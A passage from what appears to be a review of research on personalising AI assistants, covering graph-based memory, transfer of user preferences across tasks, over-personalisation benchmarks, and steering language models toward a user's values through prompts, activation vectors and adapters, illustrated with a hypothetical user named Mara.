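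To answer a question, the system finds up to five items that best match those in the question, then follows links from them for up to two steps, stopping at 15 items. It adds the result to the prompt as compact text.

The system also deletes the lowest-scoring items every 400 messages. An item's score depends on how recently and how often the agent has used it, how many links it has and how old it is. In a test on a graph of 27,021 items, the system deleted 9.8% of them, and the share of correct answers fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the score doesn't measure how much an item matters. If Mara mentioned her father's drug allergy once, a year ago, the allergy could score lower than her favourite café.

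Updating is difficult too. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a memory that only adds entries with one that can also revise them. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, allowing revisions raised the share of correct answers from about 28% to over 50%, although in one configuration only about 14% of the revisions were correct. Hu and colleagues never let the memory delete entries, citing earlier work which argues that old facts can still be useful, for example when someone mentions a former job. This is a reason to give the link about stairs an end date instead of erasing it.

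### Graphs compared with plain text

Rusu and his co-authors also tested whether the graph improved recall. They used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories. The plain-text alternative stored each message unchanged and retrieved the five most similar to the question. A language model judged the answers, with these percentages correct:

| What the question asks about | Number of questions | Graph | Plain text |
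|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the user stated | 70 | 77.1 | 92.9 |
| Something the assistant said | 56 | 60.7 | 91.1 |
| The user's preferences | 30 | 23.3 | 36.7 |
| Facts that changed | 78 | 51.3 | 59.0 |
| Information from several conversations | 133 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Dates and the order of events | 133 | 29.3 | 27.8 |
| All questions | 500 | 45.4 | 53.6 |

The graph did better only on questions about dates and order, where it got two more of the 133 right. The result for preferences is also uncertain because the difference is only four correct answers, 7 against 11. The gap is widest for questions about what the assistant had said, probably because splitting a message into items loses its wording. Rusu and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own design, which used one small model to build the graph.

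Other studies disagree about whether graphs help. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to implementation details that papers often leave out. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) cites ENGRAM, a system that only sorts memories into events, facts and procedures but performs about as well as more complex systems.

Keeping the original text seems wise in any case. On the longer histories in LongMemEval, Hu and his co-authors searched the raw text and found 71.1% of the relevant conversations among the top five results. Searching only summaries, extracted facts and keywords found at most 70.6%, while searching these together with the raw text found 76.9%. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the agent stores short pieces of text with their sources and builds a graph only from the pieces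 relevant to the current request.

These benchmarks mainly test whether an agent can recall what someone said. The best reason to store Mara's values in a graph is to help the agent apply the right priority under the right condition, and none of these comparisons measures that.

### Editing the graph after feedback

An early method for correcting a graph came from Sun, Du and Chen (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Tuning*. In their example, a user has a vegetarian dog, so the system removes the triple (Dog, Enjoy, Meat) and adds (Dog, Enjoy, Vegetable). The language model's parameters stay the same. The method tries to raise the probability of the answer the user wanted:

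P(a | q) = Σ P(z | q) × P(a | q, z)

Here q is the question, a is the user's answer and z is a triple. The formula multiplies the probability of retrieving each triple by the probability of giving the user's answer with that triple, then adds the results. Suppose the assistant recommends vegetarian food 10% of the time when it retrieves the meat triple and 90% of the time when it retrieves the vegetable triple. With only the meat triple in the graph, the probability is 0.1. If the system adds the vegetable triple and retrieves each half the time, it rises to

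0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

and removing the meat triple raises it to 0.9. The algorithm therefore adds the triples that most support the user's answer and removes those that least support it, stopping as soon as the answer is probable enough.

For Mara, this could cause the same mistake as a badly merged note in PAHF. If she rejects a train to the wedding, the algorithm might delete (Mara, takes, trains), because this method's triples have no conditions to limit the correction to family travel.

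Sun and colleagues tested the method on false statements about the world, which stood in for personal facts that a model wouldn't know. Llama 3 8B favoured the user's answer in 94.6% of cases with the method, compared with 54.4% with the best alternative and 33.5% with no correction. When they rephrased the questions, the method scored 86.9%. Every alternative changed the model's parameters, so the results favour keeping personal facts outside the model, but they don't show that a graph works better than a sentence in the prompt.

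### Personas and other people's data

Some designs use a graph to combine one user's history with other users' histories. *PersonaAgent with GraphRAG* (Liang, Zhang and Guo, 2026) links each past interaction to its category and to the concepts it mentions. For a new task, the system retrieves similar interactions from the user's own history and from other users' histories, then adds them to the prompt along with the user's favourite categories and any relevant concepts.

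They tested it on tasks from LaMP, using the 100 users with the longest histories. Compared with an earlier persona agent, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 65.3% on tagging movies and from 79.6% to 80.4% on categorising news, and the average error in predicted product ratings fell from 0.241 to 0.216. None of these tasks tests values, since someone's movie tags reveal little about what they would give up for their family. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of other people's data. The system picks past interactions by comparing their words, which doesn't require links between them.

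In one of Liang, Zhang and Guo's examples, a model labelled an article about a school-shooting survivor's essay in *Teen Vogue* as "women" because the user had often read about women's protests. After the researchers added similar articles from other users' histories, the model chose the correct label, "politics". They describe other users' data as a corrective signal, which makes sense when most people would agree on the label. But if most travellers fly on a route where Mara takes the train, the same correction would push her assistant away from her values.

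A graph can instead stay under the user's control. In *Enhancing Recommendation Systems Using Large Language Models and Personalized Knowledge Graphs*, Spadea proposes keeping each person's graph on their own device and updating it through conversation. In early results on movie preferences, a small language model trained to fill in missing links got its first guess right 24.9% of the time, compared with 15.0% for a specialised graph model. Spadea also plans to test whether editing the graph changes recommendations more effectively than asking the model for something different.

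### Finding and repairing an error

When a booking is wrong, the agent has to work out what to repair. In *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, Kim, Islam and Goel (2026) gave an agent a task–method–knowledge model, which describes the agent's own process in terms of its goals (tasks), the ways it carries them out (methods) and the information it uses (knowledge).

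Their agent, SAMI, introduces online students at Georgia Tech to classmates with shared interests. It extracts details such as hobbies and locations from students' posts and stores them in a knowledge graph. When a student objects with a message such as "I don't live in New York," SAMI compares the message with descriptions of its tasks to find which task caused the error. It then checks the stored data and the original post, classifies the error, runs the repair function for that task and explains the change to the student.

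The researchers built 20 test cases from real student data, five for each of four types of correction: SAMI had invented, missed or misread a detail, or the student's circumstances had changed. SAMI identified the faulty task and the type of error in 15 cases, corrected the graph in 18 and explained the correction accurately in all 20. It did worst on invented and missed details, fully succeeding in three of five cases for each. The researchers deliberately kept the test messages short. In a preliminary check with more detailed messages, SAMI handled all 20 cases.

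This is encouraging evidence that an agent can turn a brief complaint into the right edit. But all four types of correction concerned the same task, extracting details from posts, so they barely tested whether SAMI can identify which part of its process failed. Mara's assistant would need to do that, since an error in any of its modules can cause a bad booking. Her complaints may also have no single correct repair, unlike a mistake about a student's city. Mara might not know herself whether a complaint about the coach reflects a general priority or only this trip. Kim and colleagues scored the edits and explanations but not the recommendations SAMI made afterwards.

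### Whether a graph makes an agent auditable

A common argument for graphs is that users can read them. Sun and his co-authors call their method interpretable because people can understand the triples it adds and removes. In *Matching Game Preferences Through Dialogical Large Language Models*, Fabre, Egret and Bellot (2025) go further by proposing to connect a language model to GRAPHYP, a graph that represents people's preferences through their search behaviour. The model would choose explicit steps through the graph, such as visiting an item or finding shared neighbours, and leave a trail that users could follow. Theirs is a perspective paper that compares systems using ratings such as "high" and "weak" instead of measurements.

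Klingefjord and colleagues set a stricter standard for auditability, under which people should be able to see both where the stored values came from and which values were relevant to a particular output. Mara's graph meets the first requirement because each link has a source, but the graph by itself can't show which values were relevant to an output. The assistant may fail to retrieve a link, or retrieve it and then choose the train for another reason, such as a tendency learned in training.

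An agent can explain its changes accurately even when its diagnosis is wrong. SAMI did this in all five cases where it misidentified the task or the type of error. A log of retrieved links is better evidence than the agent's explanation because it records what was in the model's prompt, but it can't show whether the model used those links.

A more direct test is to change one link and run the request again. Suppose the assistant chooses the train to Aunt Ruth's in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 6 of 20 after a tester removes the link that puts the climate first on short journeys. The link clearly affected the choice. If the assistant still chose the train in 17 runs, either the model wasn't using the link or another reason, such as the fare, was enough by itself. The tester would have to remove that other reason too to find out which. Sun and his co-authors ran a simple version of this test and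 showed that editing a graph can change a model's answers when one fact determines the answer. Mara's bookings depend on several values, so those results are only weak evidence that her graph would control them.

Designers could make the agent's actions follow the record more reliably by having a program apply the stored priorities and conditions. The language model would still have to describe each option correctly, for example by recording that a three-hour train journey includes a change with stairs. Mara could then check the priorities in her graph, the description of each option and the program's calculation separately.

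## Carrying preferences over to new tasks

Transfer means using what an agent learned about a user in one task to act well in a different one. Suppose an assistant's records about its user, Mara, come only from her trips and her mail, and include a note that she usually picks the cheapest decent hotel. When she writes, "Find someone to look at my knee," the assistant has to work out which of those records still apply to choosing a doctor.

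### Four kinds of transfer

| What changes | Example | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The assistant books a work trip the way Mara liked the last one | Her preference and the circumstances behind it |
| The domain | It uses her travel choices to pick a heating tariff | The reason for her choices, and her belief that it applies here too |
| The underlying model | Its developer switches to a new language model | What a model takes the stored record to mean |
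| The user | It guesses her choice from other travellers' choices | The similarity between her and them on this particular matter |

Preferences usually carry over most easily to new requests of the same type, as they did when the PAHF agents handled new household and shopping tasks. Even then, a preference may not fit new circumstances. Mara's taste in work trips, for example, stops applying once her father comes along. Applying a preference in a new domain also requires knowing the user's reasons and beliefs. Mara's train journeys suggest she would want a green heating tariff only if she took them for the climate and believes the tariff cuts emissions.

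The same written record of a user's preferences can have a different effect on a different model. For example, rules written by GPT-4 guided Llama models less well than rules written by Llama. How well it works to borrow from other users, as CoPL does, depends on the subject, because someone who shares Mara's taste in trains may want a very different doctor.

### A summary that any model can read

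In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue that storing a person's preferences as vectors or user-specific parameters ties them to a particular model, while a short written summary would work with any model. They trained AlignXplore+, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write such summaries. For each of a user's past choices, it reads the context, the option the user preferred and the one they rejected. When new choices arrive, it revises the old summary without rereading the whole history.

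The researchers first made examples for it to imitate:

1. A larger model reads the early part of a user's history and the options in one later choice, but not which option the user picked. It summarises the preferences that bear on that choice. It does this for several later choices.
2. A model uses each summary to predict the choice it was written for. The researchers discard summaries that lead to a wrong prediction.
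3. The larger model merges the remaining summaries into one. The researchers keep the result only if it predicts at least 80% of the choices they test it on.

This produced about 540,000 examples from Amazon book histories, news clicks and preferred replies in online discussions. Reinforcement learning then improved the summaries. A separate model reads a summary, and the reward is the probability it gives to the option the user really chose. The first summary in a sequence also earns credit for its later revisions:

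R(first) = r(first) + γ × average R(revised)

Here r is the immediate reward, R is the total and γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.5, a first summary that gets a reward of 0.7 and leads to revisions averaging 0.8 has a total of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1. The second term discourages summaries that predict the next choice but are a poor basis for updates. Without it, accuracy on discussion replies fell from 73.7% to 71.0% when the model revised its summary partway through the history.

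The table compares AlignXplore+ with summaries from its base model, Qwen3-8B, and with TALLRec, a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned to predict choices directly from the raw history. The figures are percentages, mostly of correct predictions, and the average covers all nine tests.

| Test | TALLRec, no summary | Qwen3-8B summaries | AlignXplore+ summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks | 82.0 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
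| Books | 94.9 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Films | 97.9 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Choosing discussion replies | 66.3 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Choosing replies by style | 70.2 | 87.5 | 86.3 |
| Writing a reply | 47.4 | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Average | 70.5 | 72.1 | 75.1 |

The fine-tuned model was clearly better at recommending news, books and films, while the summaries were better for choosing and writing replies. An assistant that only booked trips might therefore do better without a summary. TALLRec is also the study's only baseline tied to one model, and it doesn't store a vector or parameters for each user. The argument against storing such vectors is that a dissimilar model can't use them. That argument is sound, but it isn't based on a measured comparison.

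The summaries did work with other models. When Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B used them, accuracy was 0.8 to 17.7 points higher than with summaries from the untrained Qwen3-8B, depending on the model and the type of task. But the summaries depended heavily on histories that included the options people had rejected. Without those options, accuracy on discussion replies fell from 75.0% to 63.8%, so Mara's assistant should record the flights she passed over as well as the trains she took.

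The evidence on new domains is weaker. AlignXplore+'s summaries of people's choices among discussion replies predicted news clicks 74.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for Qwen3-8B's summaries and 49.9% for TALLRec. When AlignXplore+ predicted reply choices from news clicks, it was right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that clicks reveal too little about a person.

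But the clicks and the discussion replies came from different people. The researchers had no data on the same users in both settings, so they paired the 1,000 most similar users across two datasets and swapped their tests. The experiment therefore mixes transfer between domains with transfer between users. The 74.9% is higher than the 71.4% that AlignXplore+ reached in the main test using people's own news clicks. The two groups of users differ, but a stranger's history should not predict someone's clicks better than their own history does, so part of the score may reflect what most readers would click.

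### Whether values transfer better than preferences

The argument for storing a user's values assumes that values are stable across situations and that they explain people's preferences. If both assumptions hold, a value learned in one domain should predict choices in another. For example, knowing that a user prefers trains doesn't help an agent choose a heating tariff, but knowing that the user cares about the climate might.

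The first premise is partly true. People's most important values are fairly stable, but the priority they give each one depends on the situation.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) provides some evidence for the second premise. It reports that when people set weights on the nineteen Schwartz values to reorder their social media feeds, the weights they chose reflected their questionnaire scores. However, they were adjusting values directly, which is closer to filling in a second questionnaire than to choosing a hotel. More than one value can also explain the same choice, as with Mara's six train journeys.

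The argument needs a third premise, that the agent can work out the right value from the choices it sees. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with someone who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned the value would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned the surface pattern would recommend only family doctors.

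In one experiment, language models were given between 5 and 40 choices made by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes casually. The styles were then swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm wrote casually, and the models had to predict which tool the user would choose. Across nine models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1, the predictions followed the user's value rather than the style only 30% of the time. Extra examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

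Because the examples fit both explanations equally well, these figures show which explanation the models favour, not how often they are wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. But an assistant with the same tendency would conclude from Mara's bookings that she likes trains, not that she cares about the climate. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, which is a reason to ask Mara for her values instead of leaving the assistant to infer them.

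The most direct test of transfer between domains uses personality traits rather than values. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, worked with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An anxious traveller who wants a long layover may also want a long guarantee on a laptop. The researchers gave a language model five of a user's preferences, none of them about the subject of the question, and had it pick one of four answers. On 200 questions from an existing benchmark, the results were:

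- 46.3% correct with no preferences
- 67.5% with preferences that reflected various traits
- 82.5% with preferences that shared the trait behind the right answer
- 72.9% with those same preferences plus two that didn't fit.

This supports the idea that something general about a person links their choices in different domains. Zhao and colleagues describe the gain from the mixed preferences as slight, but it makes up 21 of the 36 points, so much of the benefit didn't depend on finding the right trait. The users were also invented. On a second set of questions, which the team wrote around the traits, the matching preferences raised accuracy from 25.8% to 63.0% and the mixed ones only to 29.3%. A strong effect is unsurprising there because the answers came from the traits. Finding the useful preferences in an unlabelled history was harder. A search tool trained for this reached 43%, compared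 with 30% for an ordinary search by meaning.

An agent that has been told a value can act on it in several domains. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four web agents 14 tasks on copies of shopping, travel, dining and housing sites. Stated values consistently moved the agents' choices in the expected direction, although discounts and advertisements often overrode those values.

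None of these studies tests whether a real person's values, learned in one domain, predict their choices in another better than their preferences do. It is plausible that they do, but for now the assistant should treat a transferred value as a guess that needs checking.

### Preferences applied where they do not belong

Mara's frugality about hotels is not a reason to choose a cheap doctor. A cheaper hotel means a little less comfort for a night, whereas she might lose the use of her knee with a cheaper doctor. Storing the value instead of the preference wouldn't prevent this mistake, because "saving money" applies to doctors as easily as to hotels. How much she would give up to save money doesn't carry over from one to the other. The error may also be hard to trace, since Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that agents with no stated values leaned towards frugality anyway.

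Models can apply a stored preference to a task where it is irrelevant. Researchers call this failure over-personalisation, and several recent benchmarks measure it. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a stored preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, while four models did so 6% to 38% of the time. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases and the best model did so in 12%.

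Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests models for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and undue agreement with the user, using 1,700 items built from long conversations with 20 users. Adding a memory system lowered models' overall scores by 26% to 61%. On questions that had nothing to do with the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with a more elaborate memory system. A model without memory has no personal details to bring up, so the gap between the two memory systems is more informative than the near-perfect score. The memory systems often retrieved notes that had little to do with the question, and the models then gave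 the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) sets a harder test by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation. In one example, someone at a market wants advice on which coffee to buy, and their stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand and nothing else. In one situation they have plenty of credit, and in the other they can afford only the self-serve urn. The researchers tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on the benchmark's 1,227 pairs.

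When the models chose from four replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, they got both right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list, but in its own reply it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

These figures leave out replies that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one thing if the user is alone and another in company. This makes scoring easier but excludes what may be a sensible response to uncertainty. Language models wrote the situations and judged the replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead collects users' own judgments of replies that use their memories in different ways, so it may give a better idea of which personal references people mind.

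Most of this evidence concerns conversation. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether memories from one domain leak into another, leaves tool-using agents to future work.

### Separating the decision from the answer

Models often use a preference even when they can identify it as unsuitable. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tests this on *BenchPreS* (2026), where an average of 1.7 stored preferences suit each situation and 3.3 don't. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but when it wrote a reply, a judge gave it 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly those preferences showed.

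To explain the difference, the researchers measured how strongly a model leans towards applying a preference:

s = ln [P(apply) / P(suppress)]

A positive score means the model applies the preference. Suppose the assistant's score is 2 for Mara's wish for clear explanations and −1 for her preference for cheap hotels. Telling it to write a reply after deciding might add 1.5 to both, giving 3.5 and 0.5. The wish for clear explanations still scores higher, but the assistant now applies both preferences. Jang and colleagues found this kind of shift. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores reduced the misuse of preferences while largely preserving the use of suitable ones. The correction needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers may not have with a paid service.

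A simpler remedy is to have the model label each preference before it replies. This cut Gemma's score for unsuitable preferences from 9.44 to 1.83, but its score for following suitable ones also fell, from 8.23 to 6.81. A modular agent could go further by labelling preferences in a separate call and leaving the note about hotels out of the prompt for the reply. The labels would still contain errors. On the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, with preferences stated outright, the four models that Jang and colleagues tested without extended reasoning labelled 19% to 26% of the unsuitable preferences as suitable, even when labelling was their only task.

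The wording of a request can help with the decision too. Feng and colleagues built a method that estimates how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way if they wanted the preference applied:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose the assistant starts out 50% confident that Mara wants a cheap doctor. She might leave price out of her message 30% of the time if she wants one and 95% of the time if she doesn't. Her message doesn't mention price, so the probability that she wants a cheap doctor falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.475), or 24%. The researchers report that the method resolved nearly 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant.

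### Context, distance and questions

The note about hotels would do less damage if it recorded where it came from, for example "picks the cheapest decent hotel; four work trips, travelling alone". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends asking which tasks, tools and time periods a preference may govern, and whether the agent should treat it as advice or act on it by default. Recorded context helps only if the agent uses it. In tests with users based on television characters, Li and colleagues found that some systems stored a preference but failed to retrieve it when making a decision.

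The agent can also trust a preference less the further it gets from the original task. One way is to mix what it learned with a typical person's weight in the new domain:

weight = λ × learned weight + (1 − λ) × typical weight

Suppose Mara's hotel bookings suggest that she gives price a weight of 0.6, while people typically give it 0.3 for hotels and 0.1 for doctors. The estimate for a new task is an average of her weight and the typical one, where λ is the share given to hers. For another hotel, λ might be 0.9, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. For a doctor, λ might be 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

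Choosing λ takes judgment. As a rough guide, *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) allows inferences between neighbouring domains but not between unrelated ones. If a user likes bullet points in work emails, an agent may infer that they want a structured meeting summary, but not that they want blunt replies in casual chat. This guide would not have prevented the coffee mistake, because both situations involved the same person ordering the same drink, so the agent has to check the circumstances as well as the subject.

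Changing the prompt or shortening the list of memories has had limited success. Instructions that distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied reduced how often Claude Opus 5 chose the unsuitable reply from 11.5% of cases to 3.6%, but Lu and colleagues found a smaller effect on replies that models wrote themselves. Cutting the list of memories from 16 to 5 did not consistently improve results.

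When the circumstances leave real doubt about what Mara would want, the assistant can ask her, since seeing the wrong doctor would be far worse for her than spending a minute on a question. It should ask about the trade-off, for instance whether she would pay more to see a knee specialist this week. If she says yes, the assistant should store her answer as a preference about urgent medical care, so that it doesn't also choose expensive options elsewhere, such as when booking hotels.

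## Turning stored values into behaviour

An assistant can hold an accurate record of its user's values and still give her the advice it would give anyone. Suppose Mara asks: "I could give a talk in Lisbon that might get me promoted. I'd have to fly, stay in a rough part of town and leave Dad on his own for two nights. Should I go?" The assistant first has to select the values in her profile that bear on this request. It then has to steer the language model, shifting its output to reflect those values, because selecting the right values doesn't help if the steering fails.

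### Knowing a value and acting on it

Language models are often better at identifying which action fits a value than at acting as someone who holds it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different Schwartz value. Four models picked the action that best fitted a named value 88.7% of the time. When the researchers told them to answer as a person who strongly held that value, accuracy fell. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points for achievement.

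With no value specified, ten models made almost the same choices. How often they picked each value correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 between people. Part of this difference is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions and most models answered 15,000. Even so, a user will probably get much the same advice from any unsteered model.

The gap is wider when models write their own replies. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which of ten values they would encourage in a given situation, then had them write advice for it. GPT-4o's advice scored 0.45 for matching its stated values, where a perfect match scores 1 and random labels score about 0.30. Having it reason in four steps before replying lowered the score to 0.42. Reasoning also lowered the scores of two other models, but slightly raised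 Gemini 3 Flash's. These were the models' own stated values, so the study shows only that stating a value doesn't ensure that the reply expresses it.

### Selecting the values for one request

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, separate selection from steering. Their profiles come from the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. They centre each person's scores on that person's own average, so a negative score marks a value that matters less to the person than most of the others do. A language model then labels the request, giving each of the nineteen values a relevance of 1 if it is central, 0.5 if it is partly involved and 0 if it is irrelevant. The system multiplies the two numbers:

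s_v = u_v × r_v

Here u_v is the user's score for value v, and r_v is the relevance of that value to the request. For Mara's question about Lisbon, the numbers might be:

| Value | Mara's score, u | Relevance, r | Product, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Benevolence–caring | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Security–personal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Achievement | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

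The system steers towards the two values with the highest products, which here are nature and caring. It also looks for up to two relevant values with negative scores and tells the model to play them down, so the reply should give little weight to the promotion. If no value is relevant, as when Mara asks for a currency conversion, the system does not steer the model.

Mara values caring more than nature, but nature has the higher product because the flight is central to her question. This order has no further effect, because the prompt describes both as values she holds strongly and the system applies both steering vectors at the same strength. The products therefore determine which values are selected, but not how much of one Mara would give up for the other. The choice between the train and the flight to the wedding depended on that trade-off, so selection alone could not have settled it.

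Putting the numbers in the prompt may not solve this. In a small case study, *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) had GPT-4o play an IT worker choosing how to spend an evening. The worker scored 0.9 for self-direction and between 0.2 and 0.6 for hedonism. The model chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and with a probability of 0.93 when it was 0.6. The paper concludes that the model gives the dominant value too much weight. The study covers only one scenario, has no human answers for comparison, and uses going to the gym as an expression of self-direction, which isn't an obvious match. Still, the model's choices changed little despite the large change in the hedonism score.

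Selection also depends heavily on the relevance labels. If the labeller overlooked Mara's father and gave caring a relevance of 0, personal security would take its place, and the reply would ignore her most important value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that one situation can raise different values for different people, but their labeller gives everyone the same relevance scores. A designer should also accept only targets with a positive product. If only nature and achievement were relevant, the second-highest product would be 0, the same as for every irrelevant value.

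### Prompts, vectors and adapters

Once the system has its targets, it can steer the model through three channels. The simplest is the prompt, where the system adds the names and definitions of the selected values and tells the model to give advice consistent with them without naming them. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) found that a broadly similar prompt can shift the values in a model's replies even without optimizing the wording.

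The second channel, as in *Choice Vectors*, adds a vector to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αa

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, a is the steering vector for a value, α is the steering strength and h′ is the result. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built each vector from about 137 pairs of short replies, in which one reply strongly expressed the value and the other didn't. They used the main direction in which the paired activations differ, instead of subtracting averages.

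If a layer had only two activations, h = (2, 1), adding a nature vector of (0.5, −1) at strength 1 would give (2.5, 0). Also adding a caring vector of (0.3, 0.8) would give (2.8, 0.8). The second activation is almost back to its original value of 1 because the two vectors largely cancel there. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that values in tension may interfere with each other in this way. They limited the system to two targets partly because additional vectors tended to weaken each vector's effect and make the text less coherent.

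They also expect a vector to help neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and suppress opposing ones. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether vectors have this structure. They placed twenty values around the circle at intervals of 18 degrees and predicted the similarity between any two vectors from the number of steps between them:

similarity = cos(18° × steps)

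This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. In a version of Qwen3.5 9B without instruction tuning, vectors built from many contrasting replies correlated with the prediction at up to 0.51. In the instruction-tuned version, the kind assistants use, the best correlation was 0.33. Vectors trained directly to change the model's output did not reliably match the circle, although they steered about as well. A nature vector may therefore also push Mara's advice away from achievement. That would suit her in this case, but not a user who cared about both nature and achievement.

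The third channel is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. The researchers trained one adapter per value with direct preference optimisation, which makes the value-expressing reply in each pair more probable relative to the other reply and needs no separate reward model. Adapters trained on short replies produced advice too brief to deal with the trade-offs, so the researchers used GPT-4o to expand the replies before training.

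| Channel | Access it needs | Cost of preparation | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any model, including one behind a paid service | A definition of each value | Remove the text |
| Activation vector | The model's activations while it writes | Contrasting replies and a search for a suitable strength | Set α to 0 |
| Adapter | The model's parameters | Longer contrasting replies and a training run for each value | Unload the adapter |

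All users of the same model share one set of nineteen vectors or adapters, and only the selection differs between them, so none has to be trained for Mara. This makes the method much cheaper than fine-tuning a model per user. The whole study took roughly $900 and 24 hours of GPU time. But the set covers only the values on Schwartz's list, which doesn't include Mara's wish to save money.

Adding two adapters can cause interference, just as adding two vectors can. A router that weights adapters according to the input might help. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) used one to combine adapters for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but didn't test it on users' values.

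### Results on 152 value profiles

To test the three channels, Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 profiles from those of 959 people in a nationally representative US sample, taking eight for each value and making the set as varied as possible. Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict. In one, a person is offered a funded six-month residency but also helps elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins. For a user who prized achievement and self-direction, the ordinary model recommended staying at home, while every version that used the value profile recommended the residency.

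Most of the scenarios supplied training pairs. The final test combined 132 other scenarios with each of the 152 profiles, which gave 20,064 replies for each personalised method. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the replies, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each one expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The main measure was the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the scenario. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

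For the Lisbon request, Mara's profile ranks caring first, then nature, personal security and achievement. Suppose a reply ranks nature first, then caring, achievement and personal security. Each value is one place out, so the four squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × (16 − 1)) = 0.6

The table shows each method's average correlation and a language model's rating of how well the reply's reasoning supported its recommendation.

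| Method | Rank correlation with profile | Logical quality, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Activation vectors alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation vectors and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
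| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation added almost nothing, which is further evidence against using group membership instead of asking the user. Even the best method scored below the 0.6 in Mara's example, so a typical reply still got part of the user's order wrong.

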